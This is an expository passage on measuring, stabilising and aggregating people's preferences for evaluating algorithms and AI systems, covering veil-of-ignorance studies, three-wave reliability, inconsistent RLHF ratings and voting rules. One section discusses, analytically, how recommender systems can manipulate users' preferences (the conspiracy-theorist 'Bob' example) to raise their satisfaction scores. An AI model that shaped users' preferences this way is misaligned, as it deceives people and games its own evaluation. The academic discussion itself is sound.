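A person's position can also change while the system stays the same. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, about an algorithm that awards a qualification for better-paid work. The workers read how often it made mistakes for different groups, submitted their worker IDs and were told whether they had passed. The researchers had assigned the results at random.

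Among the 579 workers in the analysis, those who failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair on a 7-point scale than those who passed. Evidence of bias lowered ratings by only 0.40 points, although the biased version misjudged 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men. The workers' own result therefore affected their ratings more than twice as much as a serious difference in accuracy between women and men.

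Self-interest isn't the only possible explanation, because a skilled worker who fails has some reason to think that the algorithm makes mistakes. But workers who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings if they did fail.

This is a serious problem for anyone who judges a system by its users' fairness ratings. If the 1.04-point effect held elsewhere, an algorithm that approved 90% of applicants would be rated about 0.4 points higher than one that approved 50%, only because it had approved more of its users. That difference is as large as the effect of the biased error rates. An evaluator should at least report the ratings of successful and unsuccessful applicants separately.

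### Choosing a rule before knowing one's position

Another solution is to ask people before they know how a rule will affect them. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that people behind this veil don't know their own status, race, abilities or psychological dispositions. Rawls predicted that they would protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the overall benefit.

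Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, turned this idea into a game and ran five studies with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees from separate fields, some with many more trees than others. An AI assistant could follow one of two principles: help the players with the poorest fields, or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest. Participants expected a bigger bonus for a bigger harvest. Some chose the principle before they learned which field they had, and the others chose afterwards.

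The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the worst-off. An odds ratio of 2.6, for example, would mean a rise from 50% to 72%.

| Study | People analysed | Design | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic game | 9.3 |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 707 | Real-time game with avatars | 2.2 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
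| 5 | 196 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | no significant effect |

The second and third studies best indicate the size of the effect, since the smaller studies were much less precise. In the fifth study, participants saw charts of how each principle would divide the harvest, but no description in words. The veil may work only when the wording draws attention to disadvantage, or the study may have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

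After the round, the researchers gave each participant a random new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. Some participants' first choice had helped them but would now leave them without help. In the second study, among those in this group who had first chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among those who had first chosen to maximise the harvest, the figures were 29% and 33% respectively. Choosing behind the veil was therefore associated with a more lasting commitment to helping the worst-off, but not to maximising the harvest.

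The veil may have produced the gap between 66% and 30% mainly by keeping self-interested choices out of the count, so the gap isn't evidence that it made anyone more committed. People who knew they had a poor field could choose the principle of helping the worst-off because they would benefit, and they would naturally drop it once they had a rich field. Fewer people behind the veil could have chosen it for that reason. Keeping those choices out is still useful to an evaluator who wants to know what people will support after their circumstances change.

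### A better answer or a different question

Weidinger and colleagues argue that a choice has more authority if people still endorse it when it leaves them worse off. Such a choice is also more practical, because developers would not have to update a system whenever its users' circumstances changed. *COVID-19 double jeopardy*, on the allocation of scarce medical care, adds that people distrust officials who defend painful decisions by citing the total benefit, but accept such decisions more readily if the reasoning treats everyone as equals. On this view, the workers who failed Wang and colleagues' test gave a distorted answer to a question about fairness, and a veil of ignorance would have removed the distortion.

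The opposing view is that a veil removes knowledge along with self-interest. A patient on dialysis knows what another year of waiting is like in a way that a healthy volunteer may not. This hardly mattered in the tree game, because a bar chart showed everything at stake. In kidney allocation, asking people to set aside their own circumstances could mean ignoring those who understand the consequences best.

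It is also unclear whether people behind a veil are thinking about fairness or protecting themselves from bad luck. Weidinger and colleagues favour the fairness explanation. In their first study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just picked the option for "the most disadvantaged" will easily describe it as fair. The veil also had an effect in the fourth study, where the only other players were bots and a fair division would have benefited nobody. That result fits caution or habit at least as well as concern for others.

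The majority for helping the worst-off may also include people who would have preferred a compromise, which Weidinger and colleagues did not offer their participants. They cite earlier experiments in which people behind a veil of ignorance supported such a compromise, a principle that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total.

The veiled answer, which people give without knowing their own position, seems more valid when the question is which rule everyone should live under, since a good answer should not depend on who benefits. It is a poor substitute when the question is how a system treats its applicants or patients, because only people who know their position can say. An evaluator will often need both answers, and a large difference between them would show that support for a rule depends heavily on who expects to gain.

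It is easier to get both a veiled and an informed choice from the same people in a game than in a hospital. Weidinger and colleagues could ask for the veiled choice first because they had not yet told participants which field they had in a game about trees. Kidney patients already know that they are ill, so an evaluator can only ask them to imagine that they don't. Nobody has shown that an imagined veil would affect patients the way the real one affected players.

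## Telling a changed mind from noise

Suppose someone gives the kidney to Patient A in March and to Patient B in September. She may have had no opinion either time, formed a new one each time, read the question differently, or changed her view. An evaluator would want to act on a changed view and ignore a random click, but can't tell which occurred from the two answers alone.

### Four explanations for one switch

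In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported only a low correlation between the answers that the same people gave at different times on several political issues. He concluded that many of them had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people with such non-attitudes answer anyway because they want to be cooperative or don't want to seem ignorant. Even well-informed people can have non-attitudes on questions they have never considered.

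The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever seems relevant at that moment. Someone who thinks of the patients' children in March and of their years on the waiting list in September could choose differently each time and care about both. If she picks Patient A three times out of four, she still has a weak preference for A, and averaging her answers shows more accurately how she balances the considerations. For someone with a non-attitude, averaging only measures their clicking habits more precisely.

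In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen replied to Converse that much of the instability in people's answers came from the questions. A vague question can draw different answers from a person whose view has not changed. Alwin and Krosnick provide some support for this in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*. They studied 96 attitude questions from five national surveys that interviewed the same people three times, and found that consistency depended partly on question design. Questions with more response options, for example, tended to get more consistent answers. That would be hard to explain if unstable answers came only from people without opinions.

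A faulty question can also produce very stable answers. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could rate a chatbot the same way every time, and they would seem to disagree about the chatbot when they had answered different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that no retest can detect this. Researchers have to interview people about how they understood the question, or check whether answers to it relate to answers in the rest of the survey in the same way for different groups.

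The remaining possibility is that the person really changed her mind. This is the only case in which there is clearly a reason to replace the old answer with the new one.

### Why two sessions are not enough

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a method for separating real change from error. It requires three sessions, which survey researchers call waves. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, set out the model, which treats each answer as a person's true view plus a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in true views. Stability here means the correlation between people's true views in two waves, not between their answers. The two combine in a simple way:

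correlation between answers = reliability × stability of true views

With two waves, a researcher has one correlation and two unknowns, as Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, explains. A correlation of .60 fits every row of this table:

| Reliability | Stability per interval | Correlation, waves 1 and 2 | Correlation, waves 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | 1.00 | .60 | .60 |
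| .67 | .90 | .60 | .54 |
| .80 | .75 | .60 | .45 |
| 1.00 | .60 | .60 | .36 |

In the top row nobody's view changes and all the inconsistency is error. In the bottom row there is no error and people's views really do change. A third wave tells the rows apart, because error lowers the correlation between any two waves equally, while real changes add up over time. If r₁₂ is the correlation between waves 1 and 2, and so on, then:

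reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

stability between waves 1 and 2 = r₁₂ / reliability

Suppose the correlations are .60 between waves 1 and 2, .60 between waves 2 and 3, and .54 between waves 1 and 3. Reliability is (.60 × .60) / .54, or .67, and stability is .60 / .67, or .90 per interval. Most of the inconsistency in these answers is error, and people's views changed only a little.

Valera gives an example of the opposite. In the Philippines, 74 adults took a test on family planning before a training course, immediately after it and six months later. The correlation between the first two tests was only .59. The three-wave method put the reliability at .98 and the stability at .60, which means the correlation was low because the course had changed how much people knew relative to each other, not because the test was bad.

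Hout and Hastings applied the method to 265 items in the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was .92 for facts, .71 for beliefs and values, and .66 for attitudes. By topic, reliability ranged from .84 for beliefs about sex and sexuality to .49 for beliefs about race. *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey* (Hout and Hastings, 2016), a later analysis with data up to 2014, found that most of the 15 items with a reliability below .40 were about discrimination and racial stereotypes. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* (Antoun and Cernat, 2026) used a related model on household surveys from seven countries and estimated a reliability of about .94 for facts and .77 for people's assessments of their own health and satisfaction.

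By this standard, the retest of moral dilemmas, with a correlation of .66 after about a week, looks much like an ordinary attitude survey. The comparison is rough because any real change in people's views during the week also affects that correlation.

Low reliability doesn't show where the error comes from. A figure of .67 could mean that a third of the respondents answer at random and the rest never waver, or that everyone wavers a little. It could also mean that the question is vague. So although the three-wave method can show that people changed their minds, it can't settle the dispute between Converse and Achen.

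### When the three-wave method goes wrong

The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- **Random errors.** The error in one wave has nothing to do with the person's true view or with the errors in other waves.
- **Constant reliability.** The question works equally well in every wave. A variant by Wiley and Wiley assumes instead that the amount of error is constant, which lets reliability vary.
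- **No skipping back.** A person's view in wave 1 affects their view in wave 3 only through their view in wave 2.

Errors are not random if people remember their previous answers and partly repeat them. Suppose the true reliability is .67 and the true stability is .90. Memory might raise the correlations between neighbouring waves from .60 to .66 while the correlation between waves 1 and 3 stays at .54. The method would then give a reliability of .81 and a stability of .82, so some of the error would look like real change.

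A temporary change causes the opposite mistake. If a news story about a transplant scandal changes people's views in wave 2, but they return to their old views by wave 3, the correlation between waves 1 and 3 will be unusually high. If it were .60 instead of .54, the method would give a stability of 1.00 and count the temporary change as error. Hout and Hastings suspect that the recession caused a similar problem for questions about employment, because people who had a job in 2006 and lost it by 2008 may have been especially likely to find another by 2010. For one of their questions, the formula gave a reliability of 10, although the maximum is 1.

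*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that even small violations of the third assumption can badly distort the results, and that estimates vary greatly between samples when stability is low. Small samples make this worse. When Valera analysed an attitude scale given to 30 high-school students, one stability came out above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. An evaluator with six clinicians should not use this method. Even with thousands of respondents, it can't identify which individuals changed their minds, because it describes only the group.

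### Contradictory ratings in chatbot data

Many developers train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare responses, a model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to score well on that model. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers have spent years improving the later steps without checking whether the ratings express preferences at all.

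The researchers examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Few people had rated exactly the same thing twice, so the researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

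| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity (1 = identical) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These rates are hard to interpret. Under the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs are inconsistent, according to an appendix to the paper, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompts were identical but the responses differed, and a person may reasonably prefer one response to another.

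The PluriHarms rate has a similar problem. The researchers judged that four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in a way that should affect the ratings. In a pair about cruelty to a cat, for example, one prompt asked for much more graphic detail than the other. According to the paper's breakdown, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful in 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases. Without these cases, the rate falls from 36% to about 20%.

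The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent provide better evidence. Raters' two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. On average, people rated the first wording 15 points more harmful. Some may have read the first as sabotage and the second as a reckless attempt to get more power from the reactor, so not everyone would agree that the requests are equivalent.

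In a pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48 and 49 because these differences cancelled out.

### Sorting 44 cases

To find out what lay behind the inconsistencies, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the cases into four categories and suggested how developers should treat each one:

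| Category | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
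| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The categories are useful because they need different remedies. Better wording may help someone who can't decide whether a neutral reply is balanced or evasive, but it won't give anyone a deep preference about greetings.

The percentages deserve less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the categories partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They found that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, and took the strong link between content and category as support for their scheme. But a strong link was almost inevitable because the content had helped them choose the category. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently and that a non-attitude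 can look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference.

The sample also provides little evidence about moral or political questions, since only four of the 44 cases involved contested values and 26 were greetings, thanks or factual questions. The researchers selected cases with inconsistent scores, so the 57% is a share of the contradictions, not of all ratings.

None of the categories covers a changed mind. A rater who has seen the same cheerful greeting three times may have come to find it irritating, and a rater who scored a factual answer 89 and later 15 may have found a mistake in it. These explanations may be unlikely, but we can't rule them out from two scores given without reasons.

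### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts (17 prompts, according to an appendix). They repeatedly drew panels of five raters, set the threshold for harm at a score of 50, and compared panels drawn from all raters with panels drawn from the more consistent half.

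"Inconsistent" has a different meaning in this analysis. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how widely each person's scores varied within a theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in random sets of the same person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means a person's scores vary as much within themes as across unrelated prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who gives every privacy prompt a 90 will look consistent, while someone who gives five such prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 will look inconsistent, even if they would repeat those scores a year later. The ratio may therefore partly measure whether people condemn a whole topic or distinguish between requests.

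This could help explain why the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. They also describe 13.2 points as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but it is the gap between the two halves. If the halves are about equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

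Still, a developer who routinely removes inconsistent raters to clean the data would also make the chatbot stricter, by excluding people with a more permissive view of harm. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen for inconsistency in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better chatbot.

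The retests that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would avoid much of this uncertainty. They suggest repeating 5–8% of the items, with at least 20 others between an item and its repeat, so that each person sees 15 to 20 items twice. They estimate this would add about 5% to the cost of collecting ratings.

### Whether the earlier or later view should count

Even if an evaluator knows that someone changed their mind, it isn't obvious which view a system should follow. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

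The assistant has good reason to follow Alice's earlier preference here, because she foresaw the later one and asked for protection against it. But if the assistant could never accept a change of mind, she would have no way to correct a mistake. Her later preference usually reflects more experience, though it may reflect only hunger, and the later Alice is the one who has to live with the decision.

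A third candidate is Alice's considered preference, or what she would want on reflection. Using it would give the evaluator a reason to ignore the hunger and accept a new diagnosis. But an evaluator who has to guess at it could easily substitute their own view of a healthy life for hers.

Keswani and colleagues argue that whether a system should follow a person's earlier or later preferences depends on why they changed. Some participants in their kidney survey relied on fewer features in later sessions. If they were tired, a system should follow their earlier, more careful choices. If practice had helped them work out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. The participants' choices are consistent with both explanations, and collecting more choices would not necessarily show which is right.

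Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting reasons as well as choices. An evaluator could show someone two of their conflicting answers and ask what changed. "I learned that rejection often means another transplant" would support the later answer, while "I must have been in a hurry" would support whichever answer the person gave with more care. Such explanations can be wrong, but the evaluator can check whether a reason is true and whether the person applies it to other cases.

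### Preferences that discussion is supposed to change

Political theorists disagree about whether a preference should stay the same while it is being collected. Landwehr's *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation* compares two traditions. Rational choice theorists take preferences as given and study how people pursue them. Theorists of deliberative democracy expect people to revise their preferences, including their goals, as they exchange reasons.

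A result that looks like a failure to an evaluator who takes preferences as given can look like a success to a deliberative theorist. Suppose 100 people choose between kidney patients, spend a day discussing the choices with doctors and patients, and then choose again. If 30 change their answers, the evaluator has some reason to think that the first survey was unreliable or that the discussion interfered with the measurement. The theorist may see the first answers as a starting point and the second as the ones that count.

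Landwehr suggests a way to combine the two views. People derive specific preferences from more general ones using their beliefs about the world. A woman who wants a long life may want a healthy diet, therefore vitamins, and therefore fresh vegetables. If she learns that frozen vegetables contain more vitamins, she should switch to those. If she learns that diet has no effect on lifespan, she should stop caring about vitamins. Her wish for a long life stays the same in both cases. Even rational choice theory requires her to change the specific preferences, since otherwise she would no longer be pursuing her goal effectively.

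When a respondent switches her preference, evaluators can check whether her beliefs or goals have changed. She may favour giving a kidney to the patient with more years to gain because she wants each kidney to do as much good as possible. If she switches after learning that this patient's body will probably reject the kidney, the switch is easy to defend because her goal is the same. If she switches with no new belief and no change in her goals, error is a more likely explanation.

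The test works less well when the goal changes, for example if discussion persuades her that fairness matters more than total benefit. Deliberative theorists regard such changes as legitimate when good reasons produce them. Landwehr cautions that if no preference survived the discussion, people would have no independent standard for judging its results. Landwehr also warns that manipulation is harder to notice when it affects abstract goals, because people can quickly discover that a vegetable has not made them healthier but may never discover that someone has misled them about what to value.

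### When the system changes its users

The system under evaluation can change people's preferences. A news feed may give readers a taste for outrage, and then score well when an evaluator asks whether they like what they see. Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the way a person scores outcomes change over time, partly in response to the system. Standard methods for training AI systems assume that a person's scoring stays fixed.

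In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who does. Suppose a recommender shows him such content three times, and that showing him nothing of the kind would score 0:

| Whose view sets the score | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob before he saw any | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob at the time of each round | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
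| Bob at the end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will incur the initial loss to get the later gains. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-term engagement have this incentive. A satisfaction survey after months of use has a similar flaw, because it records only the views of the Bob in the bottom row. This would be true even if the survey were perfectly reliable and Bob gave the same answer every week.

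Using only the original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy content and might draw him back if he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him miserable.

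Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging a system and find a serious weakness in each:

| Standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Their final view | Ignores any objection they had before the system influenced them |
| Their initial view | Can lock in old preferences |
| The views they would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping them develop better ones |
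| Their view at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter it | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Their immediate reaction, ignoring the future | Can still reward influence such as clickbait |
| One view chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every view they could come to hold must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | May allow only inaction |

The last standard is attractive because nobody could complain from any point of view. It forbids showing Bob conspiracy theories, but it might also forbid a tutor from changing the tastes of a student who currently dislikes reading. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a perfect standard exists. They note that people help one another acceptably without one, and hope that AI systems can make similar compromises.

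Their definition of influence is useful even without a perfect standard. A system influences people if their preferences develop differently than they would have without it. An evaluator can estimate this by measuring preferences before the system arrives, then comparing later changes among users with changes in a randomly chosen group who don't use it. Without that group, the evaluator would attribute to the system changes that would have happened anyway.

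Such experiments are possible on real platforms. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites one from before the 2018 US elections in which people stopped using Facebook. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing. An experiment like this shows what a platform changed, although people would still disagree about whether following less news is an improvement.

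### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran argue that systems which interact with people will inevitably shape what they want, so developers should limit how this happens. They propose that a system should try to improve people's wellbeing within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not deepen conflicts between people's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** people should still approve when they look back on what happened.
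- **Bounded influence:** it should not change preferences too much or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it isn't clear what people want, it should keep their options open.

The constraints have to be applied together. What happened to Bob would pass a test of reflective endorsement alone, because he is glad about it by the end. It would fail the limit on influence because he was converted so quickly, and the rule about factual errors because his conversion rested on false beliefs. The rule about factual errors fits well with Landwehr's account, in which people should revise specific preferences when they learn something true.

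Kanwal and Tran express each of the first four constraints as a limit on a quantity. For bounded influence, they compare the preferences people are expected to have under the system with those they would have under a baseline, at every step. The gap at each step and the sum of the gaps must both stay below a maximum. If preferences ran along a scale from 0 to 100, a developer might allow a gap of 2 points in any week and a total of 30 over a year. A steady gap of 1 point would stay within the weekly limit but exceed the annual one after 30 weeks.

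Kanwal and Tran don't say what the limits should be or report any experiment that tests whether a system could follow them. They also leave the choice of baseline open. For a tutoring system, they suggest the right comparison may be a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students care about. They also accept that a system could do harm by leaving people's preferences alone when those preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

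The proposal also depends on measuring preferences accurately enough to detect a small shift. If someone's score moves by 15 points when nothing has happened, an evaluator can't tell from that person's answers whether a system has reached a 2-point limit on changing their preferences. Averages over large groups would reveal smaller effects, but opposite shifts in different users could cancel out.

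## From conflicting and shifting answers to a verdict

An evaluator with reliable answers from several groups still has to combine them or explain why they shouldn't be combined. The aggregation rule can determine which option wins.

Suppose 100 people rate three versions of software that schedules buses, from 0 to 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in a group gives the same ratings:

| Group | Version A | Version B | Version C |
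|---|---|---|---|
| 55 town passengers | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 35 drivers | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 village passengers | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Five common rules produce three different winners. In the Borda count, each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of first choices | 55 | 35 | 10 | A |
| Average of all ratings | 7.20 | 5.95 | 5.65 | A |
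| Borda count | 120 | 125 | 55 | B |
| Average with equal weight for each group | 5.67 | 5.00 | 6.33 | C |
| Minimum standard (lowest rating by any group) | 3 | 2 | 5 | C |

### What each rule assumes about people

Under majority rule, a passenger who would barely notice the difference counts as much as one who would lose their only bus to work. Averaging ratings accounts for how strongly people feel, but only if a point means the same to everyone. People who use the whole scale have more influence on the average than those who stay between 4 and 7.

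The Borda count treats every step down a ranking as equal. Town passengers rate B four points below A and drivers rate C one point below B, but both gaps count as one Borda point. *Robustness of voting mechanisms to external information in expectation* (2024) explains that Borda rewards options that people rank high without ranking them first, which makes it easier for polarising options to lose. This is why A loses here despite being the first choice of 55 people. The result also depends on which options are on the list. Without C, A would beat B by 65 to 35, so an evaluator could change the winner by adding an option that few people want.

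No rule can select an option that isn't on the list, such as an on-request minibus for the villages. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the example of school assignment to argue that participation based on individual preferences may hinder distributive justice.

Giving each group equal weight makes one village passenger count as much as 5.5 town passengers. This may be fair if villagers have more at stake, but the ratings alone cannot justify it. A minimum standard also protects small groups. If the minimum is 5, only C passes. But the evaluator then has to assume that a 5 means "acceptable" to everyone, and any group can block an option by rating it low enough.

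Some evaluators avoid these comparisons by not aggregating, as in the multi-actor method. Participants negotiate instead, but they may struggle to reach a final decision, according to *Robust Stakeholder-Based Group-Decision Making Framework*.

A system that makes many decisions can also serve different people at different times. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, give the example of three friends who often eat out together. Two prefer one kind of restaurant and the third another, so under majority rule the third friend never gets their choice. One remedy is to count how often each friend gets their choice, multiply the counts, and pick the split with the highest product. Over 12 dinners, majority rule scores 12 × 12 × 0 = 0, while eight dinners of the majority's choice and four of the third friend's score 8 × 8 × 4 = 256, the highest possible.

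Klassen and colleagues also include each friend's running total at several dates in the product, as though each friend at each date were a separate person. A plan that made the third friend wait through the first dozen dinners would then score 0, even if it made up for this later. Multiplying requires agreement on what counts as zero but not a common unit, since doubling all of one person's scores doubles every product and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

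### WeBuildAI: letting models of people vote

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff choose a recipient for each donation, and volunteers deliver it. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year working with the service's stakeholders to design software that recommends recipients. Staff had often chosen whatever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to needier areas could mean longer drives, so the researchers asked stakeholders how to weigh need against distance.

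The researchers built a model of each participant and had the models vote. Participants first made 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients, which differed in travel time, poverty rate, weeks since the last donation and five other factors. The researchers fitted weights to these choices using a method similar to the Bradley-Terry model. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then compared their rule with the fitted model without being told which was which. Ten picked the fitted model, and five picked their own rule.

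The two methods could draw different priorities from the same person. One staff member emphasized travel time in her choices but income and poverty in her written rule. She picked the trained model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Another participant picked his written rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers to 50 new questions and the trained model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

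For each new donation, every model ranks all eligible organisations. If there are 300, a model gives 299 points to its first choice and none to its last. The software adds up the points and shows the top twelve to a staff member, who makes the final decision.

All but one of the participants who discussed the weights thought that they should depend on people's roles. Lee and colleagues averaged the weights they proposed and divided each group's votes equally among its members:

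| Group | Models | Share if every model counted equally | Share participants chose | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

One staff member's model therefore counted as much as those of five recipient organisations. Participants favoured staff because they run the operation and know the whole system, and even donors gave their own group little weight. But when participants propose the weights, someone still has to decide how to combine their proposals. Lee and colleagues left the people who eat the food out of the vote because they usually don't know how it reaches them and the service had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

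### What the food-donation software changed

The researchers tested the software in a simulation with 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

| | Staff's actual decisions | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
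| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random produced an even lower Gini index of 32, so spreading donations evenly is not hard. More impressively, the software allocated more food to poorer areas without making drives longer. However, nobody delivered food based on its recommendations, and real volunteers might have declined some of the trips.

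The simulation also does not show that the voting produced these results. *WeBuildAI* reports no comparison with equal weights, another voting rule or the staff's models alone. Every group's average model ranked distance among its top three factors and favoured needier organisations, so many ways of combining the models might have done about as well. The results are better evidence for applying a consistent policy than for the Borda count or these particular weights.

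Participants generally liked the Borda count, though three had trouble thinking of an alternative. The top twelve often didn't include any group's first choice, as one might expect from a rule that favours compromises, and seven people asked to see those first choices. One volunteer worried that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access. She still called the software fair because people had created it together, but she trusted the organisation less. She could not tell whether other participants had put as much thought into their models as she had.

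### Modelling stable preferences

If some answers are careless or unsettled, a developer might try to build the system on stable preferences. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, using two sets of repeated kidney-allocation choices, from 30 and 80 people. They compared a separate model for each person, a single model for everyone, and a group model that also used how consistently each person answered repeated questions.

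The six comparisons covered three machine-learning methods on two datasets. Individual models were the most accurate in five, by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points over the next best. In the sixth, they correctly predicted 89.9% of choices, while both group models predicted 90.9%. Adding the stability measure improved the group model's accuracy in four comparisons, by at most about 0.2 points, and reduced it in one by 0.7 points.

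The small effect isn't surprising, because knowing that someone is consistent does not reveal which patient they prefer. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a system should give stable preferences more weight. It gives some support to modelling people separately before combining the models, as Lee and colleagues did. The average advantage is small, but a group model could still misrepresent a few people badly.

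### Minorities that an average can bury

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, grouped people by their answers instead of their positions. They asked 837 online workers in the United States to choose the better of two hypothetical models that predicted which of ten job applicants an employer would hire. Each person made 20 of these choices. The researchers then estimated how much weight each person gave to four measures of accuracy and three of fairness, and used software to sort people with similar weights into five clusters.

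The two largest clusters contained 745 people, or 89%, who showed no particular preference about fairness but disagreed about errors. Those in one cluster valued correctly identifying people who were not hired, while those in the other wanted predicted hires to be correct.

The other 92 people did have views on fairness, but these differed. A cluster of 41 favoured equal chances for Black and white applicants who had actually been hired, and also wanted the model to select people with high expertise. A cluster of 29 gave both measures negative weight. The last 22 wanted the model to select Black and white applicants at equal rates. An average would largely hide these views, and Yokota and Nakao warn that this can marginalise minorities.

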